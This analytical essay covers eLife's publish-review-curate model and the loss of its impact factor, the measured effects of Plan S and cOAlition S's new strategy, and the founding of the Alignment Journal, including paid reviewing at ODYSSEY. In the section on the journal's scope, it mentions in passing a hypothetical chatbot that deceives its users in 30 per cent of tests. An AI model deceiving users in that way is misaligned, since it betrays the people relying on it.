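eLife received over 6,200 submissions in the twelve months after it opened its new process on 31 January 2023. Editors sent 27.7 per cent of them for review, against 31.4 per cent in the last year of the old process, eLife reported. The median author waited 91 days for a Reviewed Preprint.

eLife described its submissions as stable. They were stable from month to month, but fewer papers were arriving than before. Ratan, Greene and Rele (2023), in *eLife New Model at Six Months*, reviewed eLife's data for a group that promotes open research. They counted 3,223 submissions between February and July 2023, including 292 to the old process, which authors could still choose. In the same months of 2022 eLife had received 4,242, so submissions had fallen by 24 per cent. eLife had expected this, since its forecast was 3,303. It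 had also switched to new submission software in January 2023, which made the two years harder to compare. Even so, a drop that large suggests that the new process put some authors off well before eLife had any trouble with its impact factor.

Ratan and colleagues also reported surveys of the editors. Almost 85 per cent of the senior editors who answered supported the new process at least moderately, but 58.5 per cent thought the quality of submissions had fallen and none thought it had risen. However, eLife compared the ratings of papers reviewed under the two processes and found them very similar. Both could be right, because senior editors see every submission but only papers chosen for review get a rating. The ratings would therefore miss a decline among the papers that editors turned away.

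### Eisen's removal

In October 2023 the board dismissed Michael Eisen as editor-in-chief. He had shared a satirical Onion article that criticised indifference to the deaths of Palestinian civilians, according to Times Higher Education's *Journal defends firing editor for ‘detrimental’ Palestine post* (2023). The board said it had already warned him about his conduct and that this was a further instance. A group of eLife editors said publicly that nobody had consulted them and that they disagreed among themselves about what had happened.

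The board kept eLife's new review process, which was not the subject of the dispute. It made two deputy editors, Detlef Weigel and Tim Behrens, joint editors-in-chief, and Behrens took over alone in early 2025. According to eLife, the board had independent members and representatives from HHMI, the Max Planck Society and Wellcome. The three founders therefore had a say in who led the journal.

### What Web of Science requires

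Clarivate calculates impact factors from Web of Science, its database of articles and citations. Many researchers search it for papers, and some universities and funders count only work that appears in it. The database's main list of science journals is the Science Citation Index Expanded. A second list, the Emerging Sources Citation Index, includes journals that meet 24 quality criteria but have not passed a further test of impact.

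Clarivate normally indexes everything a journal publishes. Its *Editorial policies, category change requests, and appeals process* reserves this full coverage for journals that publish only research articles "validated by peer review". A journal loses full coverage if its stated policy also allows unreviewed articles, or articles whose reviewers found reasons to doubt the results. It can then get only partial indexing, for which its publisher must supply a feed of only the validated articles. If these pass the 24 criteria, Clarivate adds them to the Emerging Sources list but gives the journal no impact factor.

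eLife's new process broke the rule because authors could turn a paper into a version of record even if its assessment called the evidence "incomplete" or "inadequate". On 23 October 2024 Clarivate put the journal on hold and stopped adding its new articles. On 12 November it told eLife that the validated papers had passed all 24 criteria and that it would index them if eLife left out everything with either of those two ratings.

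eLife kept its process and agreed to supply the feed. About 93 per cent of its versions of record had evidence rated "solid" or better and would stay in Web of Science, according to eLife (2024). A researcher searching the database would still find those papers, but a committee looking up eLife's impact factor would find none. The last one was 6.4, according to HKUST Library's *Changes to eLife’s Indexing Status*. Scopus, a rival database, moved eLife from its journals collection to its preprints collection. PubMed went on listing every version of record.

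### Was Clarivate's decision reasonable?

A Clarivate spokesperson argued that full coverage would let "untrustworthy actors" benefit from publishing poor work (Retraction Watch, *eLife won't get an impact factor, says Clarivate*, 2024). Nandita Quaderi, who runs Web of Science's editorial side, said the policy had to apply to every journal (The Publication Plan, 2025). This is a fair concern even if nobody doubts eLife's honesty, because if Clarivate made an exception for eLife, a journal that sold publication to anyone who paid could adopt eLife's written policy and demand the same treatment.

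eLife's executive director, Damian Pattinson, said Clarivate had not identified any reviewed eLife paper as lacking in quality, according to infoDOCKET's *Web of Science Index Puts eLife ‘On Hold’* (2024). That is a weak defence, because eLife's own reviewers had called the evidence in some of them inadequate. DORA (2024), the organisation behind the declaration that eLife had helped to draft, made a better argument from the fact that most rejected papers come out in another journal anyway. eLife knew of one paper that fell below Clarivate's threshold at eLife and then came out in a fully indexed journal. Clarivate's rule can therefore exclude a weak paper that carries a public warning and admit the same paper without one.

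Clarivate could answer that it cannot check every paper itself. It relies on journals' promises to reject unsound work, a promise eLife no longer made, and it can remove a journal that breaks its promise.

It is less obvious why the 93 per cent of papers that Clarivate was willing to index should not have their own impact factor. One reader of The Scholarly Kitchen (2024) suggested that a figure based on partial coverage would be badly distorted, probably upwards. It would also be easy to exploit, since a journal could publish everything but send Clarivate only its best papers to raise its average.

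Rick Anderson, a university librarian, wrote in the same article that eLife had little reason to be outraged at losing an impact factor it said it had never wanted. Pattinson had told Retraction Watch that eLife understood how much indexing mattered to authors, a view it could hold while disliking the impact factor. Another reader thought the real mistake was to let a commercial product become the standard and complain only when its owner did something unwelcome. eLife's funders could pay for the journal and change how it reviewed papers, but they had no influence over the company that issued the impact factor many eLife authors needed.

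### How many authors left

The damage looked small at first, but the next year was much worse. In the first half of November 2024, submissions from China fell sharply, but those from Britain rose, and eLife said the number of papers going out for review was unaffected.

*Rethinking how research is reviewed and published* (Behrens, Dalal and Harper, March 2026) reports that eLife reviewed and published an average of 143 articles a month in 2024 and 84 in 2025, and that it reviewed about 27 per cent of submissions in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025. These figures imply that submissions fell by 55 per cent, from about 530 a month in 2024 (143 ÷ 0.27) to 240 in 2025 (84 ÷ 0.35). The estimate assumes that eLife published every paper it reviewed, and did so in the year the paper was submitted.

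The totals that eLife released, which Rodgers and Pattinson (2026) reported, match it almost exactly:

| Period | Submissions | Submissions per month | Sent for review | Share sent for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to December 2023 | 5,590 | 508 | 1,513 | 27% |
| 2024 | 6,396 | 533 | 1,719 | 27% |
| 2025 | 2,853 | 238 | 1,013 | 35% |

The match is close because 143 and 84 are the numbers of papers sent for review, divided by twelve. It shows that eLife's two accounts agree, but it does not independently confirm them. The 2023 figures seem to leave out papers handled under the old process, and the later ones may too, though few authors were using it by then.

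eLife had received about 707 submissions a month in the first half of 2022's comparison period, February to July, so by 2025 it had lost roughly two-thirds of them. The losses came in two steps. The first followed the new process. The second followed Clarivate's decision, after a year in which submissions had been rising slightly.

The differences between countries also suggest that the impact factor caused most of the second fall. Submissions fell by 80 per cent from China, 75 per cent from Italy, 52 per cent from Germany and 40 per cent from the United States, but by only 23 per cent from France and 18 per cent from Britain. eLife had named Italy as one of the countries that rely heavily on the impact factor. Fatigue with public reviews would not obviously explain why submissions fell so much more from Italy than from France.

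The drop in submissions from China had a large effect on the total. Ratan and colleagues found that in early 2023 the United States and China together supplied more than half of eLife's submissions, with China close behind the United States. If China still supplied a quarter of them in 2024, its 80 per cent drop accounts for about 20 percentage points of the 55-point overall fall. Submissions from China fell even though the Chinese Academy of Sciences kept eLife on its list of top journals.

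eLife had asked universities and funders whether they still considered its papers when assessing researchers. More than 100 of them said yes, over 95 per cent of those that replied, including Caltech and King's College London, according to Research Information's *100 institutions declare support for eLife model*. A promise to consider a paper is easy to make, however, and doesn't say how much weight the paper will get. The person who answers a survey for a university may also have little to do with its hiring panels. Rodgers and Pattinson acknowledged a gap between what institutions promise and what their departments do.

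Behrens and colleagues said that eLife's submissions fell less than those of other journals that had lost their impact factors. They gave no figures, and those journals had usually lost theirs for misconduct, so eLife's submissions should have fallen less anyway. Still, submissions were fairly steady through 2025, and more than 2,800 teams chose the journal that year knowing it had no impact factor. This is good evidence that a journal with eLife's reputation and funding can survive without an impact factor, though at less than half its former size.

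### Did the papers get worse?

Behrens and colleagues compared ratings of significance and strength of evidence from three periods: the last year of the old process, the new process before Clarivate's decision, and the time since. They found the ratings "remarkably similar". Rodgers and Pattinson noted that editors were choosing a larger share of the remaining submissions, and argued from this that the fall in submissions had been steeper among weaker papers.

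The totals partly support them. The number of papers that editors turned away fell from about 4,680 to 1,840, or by 61 per cent, while the number they sent for review fell by 41 per cent. But that still meant about 700 fewer papers a year that the editors thought worth reviewing, so eLife did not lose only weak submissions.

The editors might also have become less selective because they had fewer papers to choose from. We would then expect the ratings to fall, unless reviewers had relaxed their standards too. Most reviewers come from outside the journal and have no particular reason to relax their standards, but they agree the final wording with an editor, who may have one.

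So the average reviewed paper probably did not get much worse. The ratings are less informative about the best work, because eLife rarely uses its top terms. In the first year it called only three papers "landmark" and three "exceptional". If a few outstanding laboratories had stopped submitting, the distribution of ratings would hardly have changed.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from eLife itself. A blog post, *Scientific Publishing Without Gatekeeping* (2025), describes a study by three German researchers who found only minimal differences between manuscripts reviewed under the old and new processes. Ratan and colleagues were outside analysts, but they worked with eLife's data, and they noted that nobody had yet compared the effectiveness of eLife's reviewing with that of traditional peer review. Experts could make that comparison by rating papers from before and after 2023 without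 knowing which process each had been through. Comparing citations of eLife's papers with those of similar papers in other journals would also help.

eLife is now closing its old process to new submissions. Few authors were choosing it, and those who did were probably unusual, so it had become a poor comparison group. But any future test of the new process will have to rely on past papers or other journals.

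### Who pays for eLife now

eLife still has the same four funders, its three founders and the Wallenberg Foundation. It charges $3,750 for each paper it reviews, according to Manusights, a company that advises authors. Since 2025 it has also signed agreements with institutions, including Imperial College London and the University of Sheffield, whose researchers can publish without an individual charge.

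eLife's *Annual Report* (2026) gives these figures:

| £ thousand | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication fees | 2,887 | 2,262 |
| Grants | 3,596 | 2,863 |
| Other income | 147 | 87 |
| Spending on publishing | 4,422 | 3,827 |
| Spending on technology | 1,626 | 1,047 |
| Spending on community work | 442 | 228 |
| Surplus before tax | 139 | 109 |

eLife's income fell by 21 per cent in 2025. It attributed the fall in fees to the change in its indexing, and the fall in grants to the planned end of some Wellcome-funded work. It kept a small surplus by cutting spending by the same proportion, including on its magazine and community activities.

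Fee income fell much less than submissions did, because eLife earns nothing from the papers it turns away and the number it reviewed fell by less. But reviewing fewer papers made each one more expensive. Total publishing costs divided by the number of papers sent for review rose from about £2,570 a paper in 2024 to £3,780 in 2025. This is a rough measure, because those costs probably include the magazine and revisions of older papers.

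Rodgers and Pattinson wrote that eLife had shown a journal could give up its impact factor and remain financially sustainable. That is true of a journal with funders like eLife's. Grants provided 55 per cent of eLife's income in 2025, and fees covered only 59 per cent of its publishing costs. Without grants, it would have spent about £2.75 million more than it earned. A journal that relied on fees would have had to make much deeper cuts after losing this many authors.

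### eLife Pathways

In March 2026 Wellcome gave eLife £2.4 million over three years for eLife Pathways, a project to build publishing software that other organisations can use. A private donor promised to match part of the grant. Wellcome's money averages £800,000 a year, which is more than eLife cut from its technology spending in 2025.

Rodgers and Pattinson called Wellcome's grant a vote of confidence and linked it to the success of the new publishing process. Wellcome has not abandoned eLife, but the grant pays for shared software, so it is weak evidence of what Wellcome thinks about ending rejection after review.

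The first partner is the Public Knowledge Project, a Canadian university group that makes free publishing software. It and eLife plan a free tool that converts articles into JATS XML, a standard format that labels the parts of a paper so that computers can process them. According to eLife, many journals, especially in poorer countries, can't afford to produce JATS XML, which makes it harder for them to get into indexes. The tool could help those journals reach readers, but it would not change the indexes' requirements.

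eLife is also working on papers that AI systems can use more easily. In an ordinary article, the evidence for one claim may be spread over several figures, a supplementary file and a separate store of data. eLife Pathways (2026) wants researchers to publish "modular" work instead, in which each claim is linked to its evidence, data and code. A reader, or a program, could then check one claim without working through the whole paper. The project has helped to develop a common format for this, the Open Exchange Architecture, and uses it in its own software.

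Research groups are using eLife's public reviews to make machine-readable versions of papers that connect claims to evidence, according to eLife's *Exploring AI’s potential for improving research engagement* (2026). A reviewer who writes that the new method is sound but the theory is incomplete has already done part of that work. eLife also argues that research articles are too long for language models to take in. This is no longer true of a single paper, but cost is still a problem when a model has to read thousands.

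Modular publishing is at an early stage. eLife Pathways met 20 people in Leiden in October 2026 to discuss a definition, and was still asking for comments on it in November.

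## 2021 to 2026: what Plan S achieved and how funders changed course

Many authors who disliked eLife's new process sent their papers elsewhere. Plan S was harder to avoid, because grantees had to follow its rules as a condition of their funding. Most of the coalition's members began applying those rules in January 2021.

### How much of members' research is free to read

In 2021, 73 per cent of articles by members' grantees were free to read. By 2024 the figure was 82 per cent, compared with 53 per cent of all articles worldwide, according to cOAlition S's *Annual Review 2024* (2025). The gap is a poor measure of what the plan achieved, because the world figure includes articles by many authors who have no grant and whose universities cannot pay fees, and because some members had demanded open access for years before 2021. The database behind both figures also doesn't show whether an article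 was free on the day of publication or had an open licence, both of which Plan S requires.

Hybrid publishing grew the most. The share of members' papers made open access in subscription journals rose from 24 per cent in 2021 to 35 per cent in 2024. Over the same period, the share in fully open-access journals rose from 34 to 41 per cent, and the share that was free only in a repository fell from 12 to 6 per cent.

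Four members checked their 2024 papers more strictly, taking licences and timing into account:

| Funder | Articles | Free to read | Fully compliant | Compliant via open-access journals | Compliant via subscription journals | Compliant via repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation | 3,479 | 90% | 82% | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| HHMI | 477 | 97% | 90% | 44% | 51% | 5% |
| Dutch Research Council | 5,616 | 90% | 69% | 33% | 65% | 2% |
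| UKRI | 28,398 | 87% | 72% | 41% | 58% | 1% |

The last three columns divide the compliant papers. About a fifth of the Dutch papers were free to read but did not comply, presumably because they appeared late or under a licence that restricts reuse.

### Would open access have grown anyway?

The coalition commissioned a consultancy to find out. De Castro, Herb and colleagues (2024), in *Galvanising the Open Access Community*, compared five members (UKRI, HHMI and the Austrian, Dutch and Polish national funders) with three funders in China, Chile and New Zealand that had little to do with Plan S. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

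effect = (members' open share after − before) − (other funders' open share after − before)

If the open share rose by 8 percentage points among members and by 10 among the others, the estimated effect would be −2 points, even though members had improved. The subtraction is meant to remove the change that would have happened without the plan. De Castro and colleagues made a second comparison with the German Research Foundation, the Flemish research funder and the American National Cancer Institute, which had similar policies but were not members.

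Open access grew more slowly among the members than in either group. The members did better than the first group only in hybrid publishing. The second group did better still in hybrid publishing, mainly because German research institutions had negotiated national agreements with large publishers.

This doesn't show that Plan S failed, because most of the members had little room to improve. Before the plan, closed papers rarely exceeded 10 per cent at any of the five except Poland's National Science Centre. The method counts a rise from 85 to 90 per cent open the same as a rise from 45 to 50 per cent, although the first cuts a funder's closed papers by a third and the second by only an eleventh. It also assumes that the two groups would have gained equally without Plan S, which was unlikely when they started so far apart.

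The Polish funder did have room to improve, and its closed share fell from 42 to 25 per cent. Its open share grew faster than those of the three funders in the first group. That is encouraging for the coalition, but it is the result of a single funder, and other changes in Poland could explain it.

The study also came early, with data ending in 2023. Many members applied the rules only to new grants, which take years to produce papers. UKRI's policy began in April 2022, and one British university published its first article with the new rights-retention notice five months later. The pooled result is largely a comparison of Britain with China, because UKRI had more papers than the other four members combined and China's funder dominated the first comparison group.

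De Castro and colleagues also counted a paper as open whichever route it took, so an older paper that became free after a year's delay would count the same as one that was free immediately. The study therefore could not detect whether such delays had ended, although ending them was one of the main things Plan S added to earlier policies.

In interviews, representatives of library consortia consistently told de Castro and colleagues that Plan S had got publishers to negotiate. Researchers were largely unaware of the plan. The coalition's annual review took the study's title as a sign that Plan S had boosted open access "after years of stagnation". The consultants were more cautious in their own summary, *Plan S: Mixed Outcomes in Advancing Open Access Publishing*, writing that the plan had not yet significantly expanded open access.

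### Rights retention as a bargaining tool

Few authors relied on rights retention to share their accepted manuscripts. Across the four funders in the table, only 436 of 27,770 compliant papers, or 1.6 per cent, used the repository route. This is an undercount, because databases usually classify a paper by its journal even if a free copy is also in a repository. Searching papers for the licence notice gives an overcount, because many authors include the notice in articles that the journal makes free anyway.

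Rights retention had more influence on universities. The University of Edinburgh extended it to all its researchers from January 2022, whoever funded them, and by mid-2024 more than 30 British universities had similar policies. British copyright law makes such policies fairly easy to adopt, but the law in some other countries makes them difficult or impossible.

So far, rights retention has been more useful in negotiations with publishers than as a replacement for paid open access. A university whose researchers' manuscripts are already free to read loses less if it cancels a publisher's contract. Jisc, which negotiates for British universities, promotes a standard contract clause that protects authors' rights. One university's open-access lead admitted to de Castro and colleagues that the rights retention policy was "a bit antagonistic", but said the university would keep paying the publishers.

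### Transformative journals miss their targets

A transformative journal had to raise its share of open-access articles every year by at least 5 percentage points and by at least 15 per cent of its previous level. A journal at 10 per cent had to reach 15 per cent the following year, and one at 40 per cent had to reach 46. Once a journal reached 75 per cent, it had to switch to full open access. In return, coalition funders could pay for their grantees' articles in transformative journals.

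| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals assessed | 2,304 | 2,326 | 996 |
| Switched to full open access | 13 | 26 | 39 |
| Met the target | 44% | 30% | 40% |
| Missed the target | 56% | 68% | 56% |
| Still eligible at year-end | 2,304 | 737 | 430 |

The coalition excused the failures of 2021 because the scheme was new. After the 2022 results, it announced that it would remove 1,589 journals from the scheme (cOAlition S, *Transformative Journals*, 2023). Only 78 journals switched over the three years, about 3 per cent of the scheme at its largest. About 71 more were due to follow in 2025, most of them at Cambridge University Press (cOAlition S, *Transformative Journals*, 2024).

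In 2023, the coalition counted journals that sent no data as having missed the target. These were 162 journals from the engineering society IEEE and one from another society. Among the remaining journals, 47 per cent missed the target.

Some publishers were unwilling to switch. Springer Nature withdrew at least six journals that had passed the 75 per cent threshold, including one in which every article was already open. But publishers could not meet the targets by effort alone, because someone had to pay for each additional open article. According to the totals in the 2024 review, coalition members supported only about 4 per cent of the world's articles from 2022 to 2024, less than the 5 to 10 per cent that the coalition's early membership suggested. A journal that had to open another 5 per cent of its articles every year therefore soon needed money from universities or from funders outside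 the coalition. The share of BMJ Group journals that met the target fell from 94 per cent in 2022 to zero in 2023.

The coalition singled out Springer Nature, Elsevier and the American Chemical Society for criticism, as Research Professional News' *Coalition S strategy head criticises efforts from American Chemical Society* reported. Journalology replied that the targets were ambitious and that the coalition had not mentioned the Nature journals, although 35 of the 36 met theirs. Learned societies and university presses generally did better than commercial publishers, although some societies had feared Plan S the most.

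In January 2023 cOAlition S confirmed that its members would stop paying for transformative journals and agreements after 2024, as the 2019 rules had said. Individual funders could still contribute to agreements where national strategy called for it, according to infoDOCKET's *cOAlition S confirms the end of its financial support for open access* (2023). Many universities paid for agreements directly, so the agreements did not depend on the coalition's money. Springer Nature's *2025 Open Access Report* records more than 63,000 articles published through transformative agreements in 2025, the first year after the deadline.

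### Did Plan S entrench author fees and large publishers?

In 2021, some scientists were already complaining that the move to open access was pushing up publication fees and might widen global disparities (Manjarrez, *As Plan S Takes Effect, Some Anticipate Inequitable Outcomes*). Critics have since argued that Plan S entrenched both author fees and the largest publishers.

Fully open-access journals, many of which charge APCs, published 44 per cent of the world's articles in 2025, nearly two million papers, and their output quadrupled in a decade, according to STM's *Gold OA continues to drive open access growth as the market matures*. Plan S probably did not cause much of this growth, because papers supported by its members moved into such journals no faster than papers supported by the funders in China, Chile and New Zealand.

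The charge is more convincing for hybrid publishing, where members' papers did increase faster than those of the same three funders. Most of the money for hybrid publishing goes through agreements with established publishers, so a library that signs with the biggest of them has less left for new journals. In a review cited by de Castro and colleagues, Jisc calculated that the largest commercial publishers would need 70 years to convert fully to open access at the current pace. In 2025, 53 per cent of Springer Nature's research articles were open access.

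Germany complicates the argument, because its main research funder never joined the coalition and its hybrid publishing grew faster than that of any member in the study. Library consortia were already signing these agreements before Plan S. The funders' endorsement probably strengthened a trend that would have continued without it.

It is hard to say how much the shift has cost. The coalition had replaced its fee cap with a push for transparent prices, and built a service where libraries could compare publishers' charges, but few publishers took part. The number of journals in the service fell from 1,871 in 2022 to 549 in 2023, mostly because Wiley withdrew, and only 105 people were registered to use it at the end of 2024. The coalition closed the service in April 2025.

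The average APC in the service's last data was $2,030. At that price, all the member-funded articles in fully open-access journals in 2024 would have cost about $177 million. This is only a rough estimate, because some journals charge nothing and many expensive ones never supplied their prices.

Subscription prices are equally hard to check. A hybrid journal should charge subscribers less as more of its articles become free, and the Royal Society published figures showing that it had done this. cOAlition S complained that Elsevier, Springer Nature and the American Chemical Society gave only general statements, so their subscribers could not tell whether they were paying twice. Some agreements save money. One university's open-access lead told de Castro and colleagues that certain contracts had cut the university's total costs by 8 per cent and included hybrid publishing at no extra charge.

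Unequal funding for fees can affect who becomes the corresponding author, the person responsible for the paper and normally for its fee. De Castro and colleagues heard of research teams choosing this author according to whose institution could pay.

The coalition replies that it always opposed hybrid journals and supported transformative arrangements only as a temporary measure. It ended that support because it feared the arrangements would become permanent. Its director, Johan Rooryck, acknowledged in the 2024 review that much of the growth in open access had come through hybrid journals, and that people increasingly criticised this route for "locking in expensive and inequitable publishing models". By then the coalition had helped devise a pricing scheme that adjusts APCs to each country's purchasing power and a tool that scores business models for fairness, but publishers don't have to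 use either.

### "Towards Responsible Publishing" and the strategy for 2026 to 2030

Late in 2023 the coalition consulted researchers on "Towards Responsible Publishing", a proposal that went beyond free access to articles. It favoured preprints, public peer review and open licences, an approach similar to the publish-review-curate (PRC) process at eLife and Open Research Europe. It also raised the question of which publishing services funders should pay for.

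More than 11,600 people responded to the long consultation on publishing by May 2024. They broadly supported preprints and open review, provided institutions recognised and rewarded the effort. Funders would find that condition hard to meet, because they control only their own grant panels. The people who chose to respond are also likely to be more interested in reform than their colleagues.

In May 2025 the coalition was still considering rules that would cover preprints, data, code and review reports as well as articles. The cOAlition S strategy that followed in November was less specific. It has three priorities:

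- Members will strengthen open access to peer-reviewed articles and revise the ten principles of Plan S to give more weight to diamond journals, PRC and preprints.
- They will support shared digital infrastructure and try to agree on a position on AI, for example on training models with CC BY articles.
- They will look for affordable and fair ways to pay for publishing, and monitor what their policies achieve.

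The listed actions mainly cover 2026 and 2027. The coalition's leaders will decide later what to do from 2028 to 2030.

*cOAlition S Releases Strategic Plan for 2026–2030* (2025), from NISO, an American standards organisation for libraries and publishers, pointed out that the new plan contains no mandate. The plan is a retreat from common rules, although the coalition presents it as an extension of Plan S. It accepts that members "cannot work in identical ways" and promises to support many routes to open access, so a publisher that dislikes one funder's terms is less likely to meet the same terms from the others. Members' existing grant conditions remain in force. The coalition, which has grown from 12 to 28 members, keeps the goal of immediate open access and now takes an interest in how papers are reviewed and paid for.

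The members had already been adopting different policies. In 2024 Austria's national funder began giving institutions block grants for publication costs. The Swiss funder stopped paying APCs for articles in special issues, because it thought their rapid growth encouraged researchers to publish too much. Wellcome began to accept an openly licensed preprint as sufficient, which the coalition had refused to do in 2019.

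Two French research bodies paid to start a European hub that gives diamond journals technical services, training and a quality standard. Diamond journals are starting from a low base. A trial count for the Gates Foundation found that they had published 1.2 per cent of the articles it had funded.

### Gates and HHMI turn to preprints

The Gates Foundation has moved furthest from the original approach. Since January 2025, its grantees have had to post their manuscripts as preprints on a recognised server, and each publication must state where readers can find the data. The foundation no longer pays APCs and says it wants to support fairer models instead, including diamond journals and Subscribe to Open. F1000 runs VeriXiv, a new preprint server for Gates grantees, and an arrangement with PLOS lets them keep publishing in its journals.

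Among the four funders that released detailed figures, Gates had relied most on fully open-access journals. These journals published 2,101 of its compliant papers in 2024, which would have cost about $4.3 million at the average fee of $2,030. Its grantees therefore have more to lose than most from the end of APC payments. A researcher at Oxford may still publish in the journal she wants through a university agreement, while her co-author in Nairobi, without such an agreement, has to find a journal that waives its fee or doesn't charge one. Readers everywhere get the preprint free and sooner, but they may not get the corrections the authors made after peer review.

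HHMI's preprint policy came into force in 2026. Two years earlier, slightly more than half of its compliant papers had appeared in subscription journals under transformative arrangements. HHMI had only 477 papers that year, so it can follow up individual cases more easily than UKRI can. It also has more control than Gates over whether preprints help its scientists' careers, because it decides whether to renew their funding. Gates can require a preprint, but most of its grantees depend on universities for their jobs.

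## 2017 to 2026: how alignment research came to have its own journal

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, has rarely been behind a paywall. Most authors post their work on arXiv, a forum or their employer's website, much as the Gates Foundation now requires of its grantees. But a researcher with a long theoretical argument often had nowhere to send it for expert review, and outsiders could not easily tell which papers were sound.

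### A web journal and a forum

Distill, an online journal, opened in 2017 to improve how machine-learning researchers explained their work. Its articles were web pages, often with interactive diagrams, and several became standard reading in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Its volunteer editors coached authors through their drafts and then had to judge the results, which made both jobs harder. They suspended the journal in July 2021 because they were burnt out and had come to think that most people writing such articles could publish on their own websites.

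The Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post and discuss their work, officially opened on 29 October 2018, according to the EA Forum's entry. Its founders wanted one place where leading researchers from organisations with very different approaches could talk to each other and to newcomers. In their launch statement, quoted by the EA Forum, they wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but the internet had made a forum the better choice. By 2022, researchers collecting the field's writing had gathered 2,138 posts from the Forum and 707 papers from arXiv.

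Researchers can share work instantly on a forum, but readers check it unevenly. A popular post may draw detailed criticism from several experts while a long technical one draws none. Researchers can also send drafts to colleagues, but they probably exchange too little criticism with people who hold different assumptions, because such criticism is uncomfortable to receive and laborious to write. University committees also give little credit for forum posts.

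### An early proposal and its critics

In early 2021 a Forum contributor proposed a Journal of AI Alignment for work that conferences were reluctant to take, such as "Logical Induction", a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing time should assign probabilities to mathematical claims. The journal would have had an editor from each large alignment organisation and some independent editors. At least one reviewer of each paper would come from a different part of the field. Authors would have to explain how their work could help to align AI and, in a separate document, whether publishing it might be dangerous. Reviews would be signed and public, because in such a small field people could usually guess who had written them.

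Most of the replies were sceptical. Some commenters expected a new journal to have so little prestige that it would harm the researchers who published in it. One had heard safety researchers dismiss a paper merely because it had appeared in a little-known venue for work on general AI. Another pointed out that the big conferences were becoming more open to safety work. They had added keywords for AI safety, and the researchers who had written the previous year's ten or so safety papers would soon be reviewing for them. This commenter thought a separate journal might isolate the field just as it was gaining acceptance, and suggested waiting eighteen months to three years, until more alignment researchers were professors at leading universities and conferences were turning away good papers.

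A physicist doubted that peer review was worth copying, because the only useful thing a reviewer had ever told them was that an equation contained a typo. The proposer conceded that private comments on a draft were often as good as a review. But readers never see those comments, and newcomers without contacts don't get any.

LessWrong, a larger discussion site with many of the same readers, later tried a smaller project. *Review AI alignment posts* asked readers to review existing posts, partly to learn what a proper review process would need. One researcher who had often complained about confused alignment work still doubted that reviews would fix it, because reviewers would have to reason better than the authors, which seemed unlikely, and would probably repeat old disagreements. This is a harder problem for alignment than for cell biology, where reviewers mostly agree on what a good experiment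 looks like.

### Conferences under strain

Machine-learning conferences offer academic credit that the Forum cannot, because computer-science departments value papers at the top conferences more than most journal articles. But the conferences have become very large. AAAI, a general AI conference, put 22,977 submissions through full review for its 2026 meeting, according to the Alignment Journal's survey of automated reviewing. If each submission needs three human reports, reviewers have to write almost 69,000 of them at about the same time.

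Such conferences commonly require authors who submit papers to review other submissions. The people who run the Alignment Journal describe these reviewers as rushed and weakly motivated. They also think that conference reviewers overvalue short-term gains in what AI systems can do, and that papers outside conventional computer science do badly. They have an obvious interest in criticising conferences, but the organisers of one conference have made similar complaints about their own system. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) publishes the papers of a yearly conference on reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from rewards. On 29 October its organisers announced that it would take submissions all year, though authors will still present accepted papers at the next conference. The conference had assigned all its reviewers at once, so it chose them by availability and not always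 by expertise. If a reviewer failed to deliver, the decision on the paper could be hurried, and new chairs had to learn the job every year.

### ODYSSEY pays its reviewers

About 120 people attended ILIAD, a conference on the more mathematical side of alignment, in Berkeley in August and September 2024. Its organisers decided to publish proceedings, and Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) acknowledged in *Proceedings of ILIAD* that the reviewing had gone badly. The organisers had randomly assigned each author two papers to review, so people often judged work outside their expertise. The nine accepted papers came out more than eight months after the conference, although the organisers thought it should have taken two months at most. Their main worry had been getting too few submissions, but they received enough and considered the papers good.

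They tried again with the second conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025. This time they promised to pay about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, whether or not the reviewer liked the paper, according to *Proceedings of ILIAD*. One reviewer of each accepted paper would get another $100 to write a "reviewer abstract", a public account of the paper for people deciding whether to read it. The Alignment Journal now calls this a review summary.

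Reviewing cost about $850 a paper, with 2.5 reviews per paper at an average of $300 each, plus $100 for the summary. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors after the conference, and the organisers wondered whether they should have tied payment to the whole discussion. They could not tell how much the money had helped the first reports arrive promptly, because the conference had also imposed a deadline. They had not yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the payments.

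The summaries are the more interesting result. Daniel Herrmann's, for example, covers a paper about when an agent that follows a particular decision theory would choose to rewrite itself. He explains the two main theorems, warns that they rest on strong assumptions, and says who would benefit from the paper, though readers hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic". Someone outside the field could learn more from this summary than from knowing that ODYSSEY had accepted the paper.

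### What the Alignment Journal accepts

Jess Riedel, one of the two ILIAD organisers who wrote that account, then started a permanent journal, the Alignment Journal, with Dan MacKinlay, a former research scientist at Australia's national science agency. In its first announcement, they described peer review as a public good. Everyone in a field benefits from knowing which papers are sound, but a reviewer gains little by writing a careful report, so researchers write too few of them.

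They considered running another conference but preferred a journal because it could publish all year, could draw reviewers from neighbouring fields, and would not require organising an event. The journal would be diamond open access, free for readers and authors.

The Alignment Journal's scope is much narrower than the field. Its editors want papers whose main claim would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. If a researcher found that a popular chatbot deceived its users in 30 per cent of her tests, the editors would probably reject a paper that reported only this figure. The paper would be in scope if she also had a precise argument that a common training method rewards deception under certain conditions, and had designed the tests to check it. A proof that the argument fails would also be in scope, because the editors want more negative results.

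Papers have to meet three criteria:

- **Correctness.** The proofs, methods and arguments must be sound, and authors must state serious caveats prominently, for example in the abstract.
- **Insight.** The paper must improve the principled understanding of intelligent systems. It need not be strictly new, so a good synthesis can qualify.
- **Value.** For at least some alignment researchers, it should be the most valuable thing they could read now.

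The third criterion makes the journal selective. For papers that are merely correct, the editors recommend arXiv or journals that check only for soundness, such as PLOS One. They will reject without review most benchmark papers, surveys without deep synthesis, and interpretability papers that describe findings about a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. For now, they are also unlikely to review work on AI governance or on how people use AI systems.

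These choices make sense for a journal meant to fill a gap, since experimental papers already have conferences. But they leave out much of what alignment researchers do, and a committee can't use the journal to compare a theorist with someone who tests models.

### From preprint to review summary

Every submission must already be public, under its authors' names, on arXiv or one of four other servers, unless those servers don't take papers of that type. As at eLife, readers therefore don't have to wait for the review. Because the names are public, reviewers know whose work they are judging.

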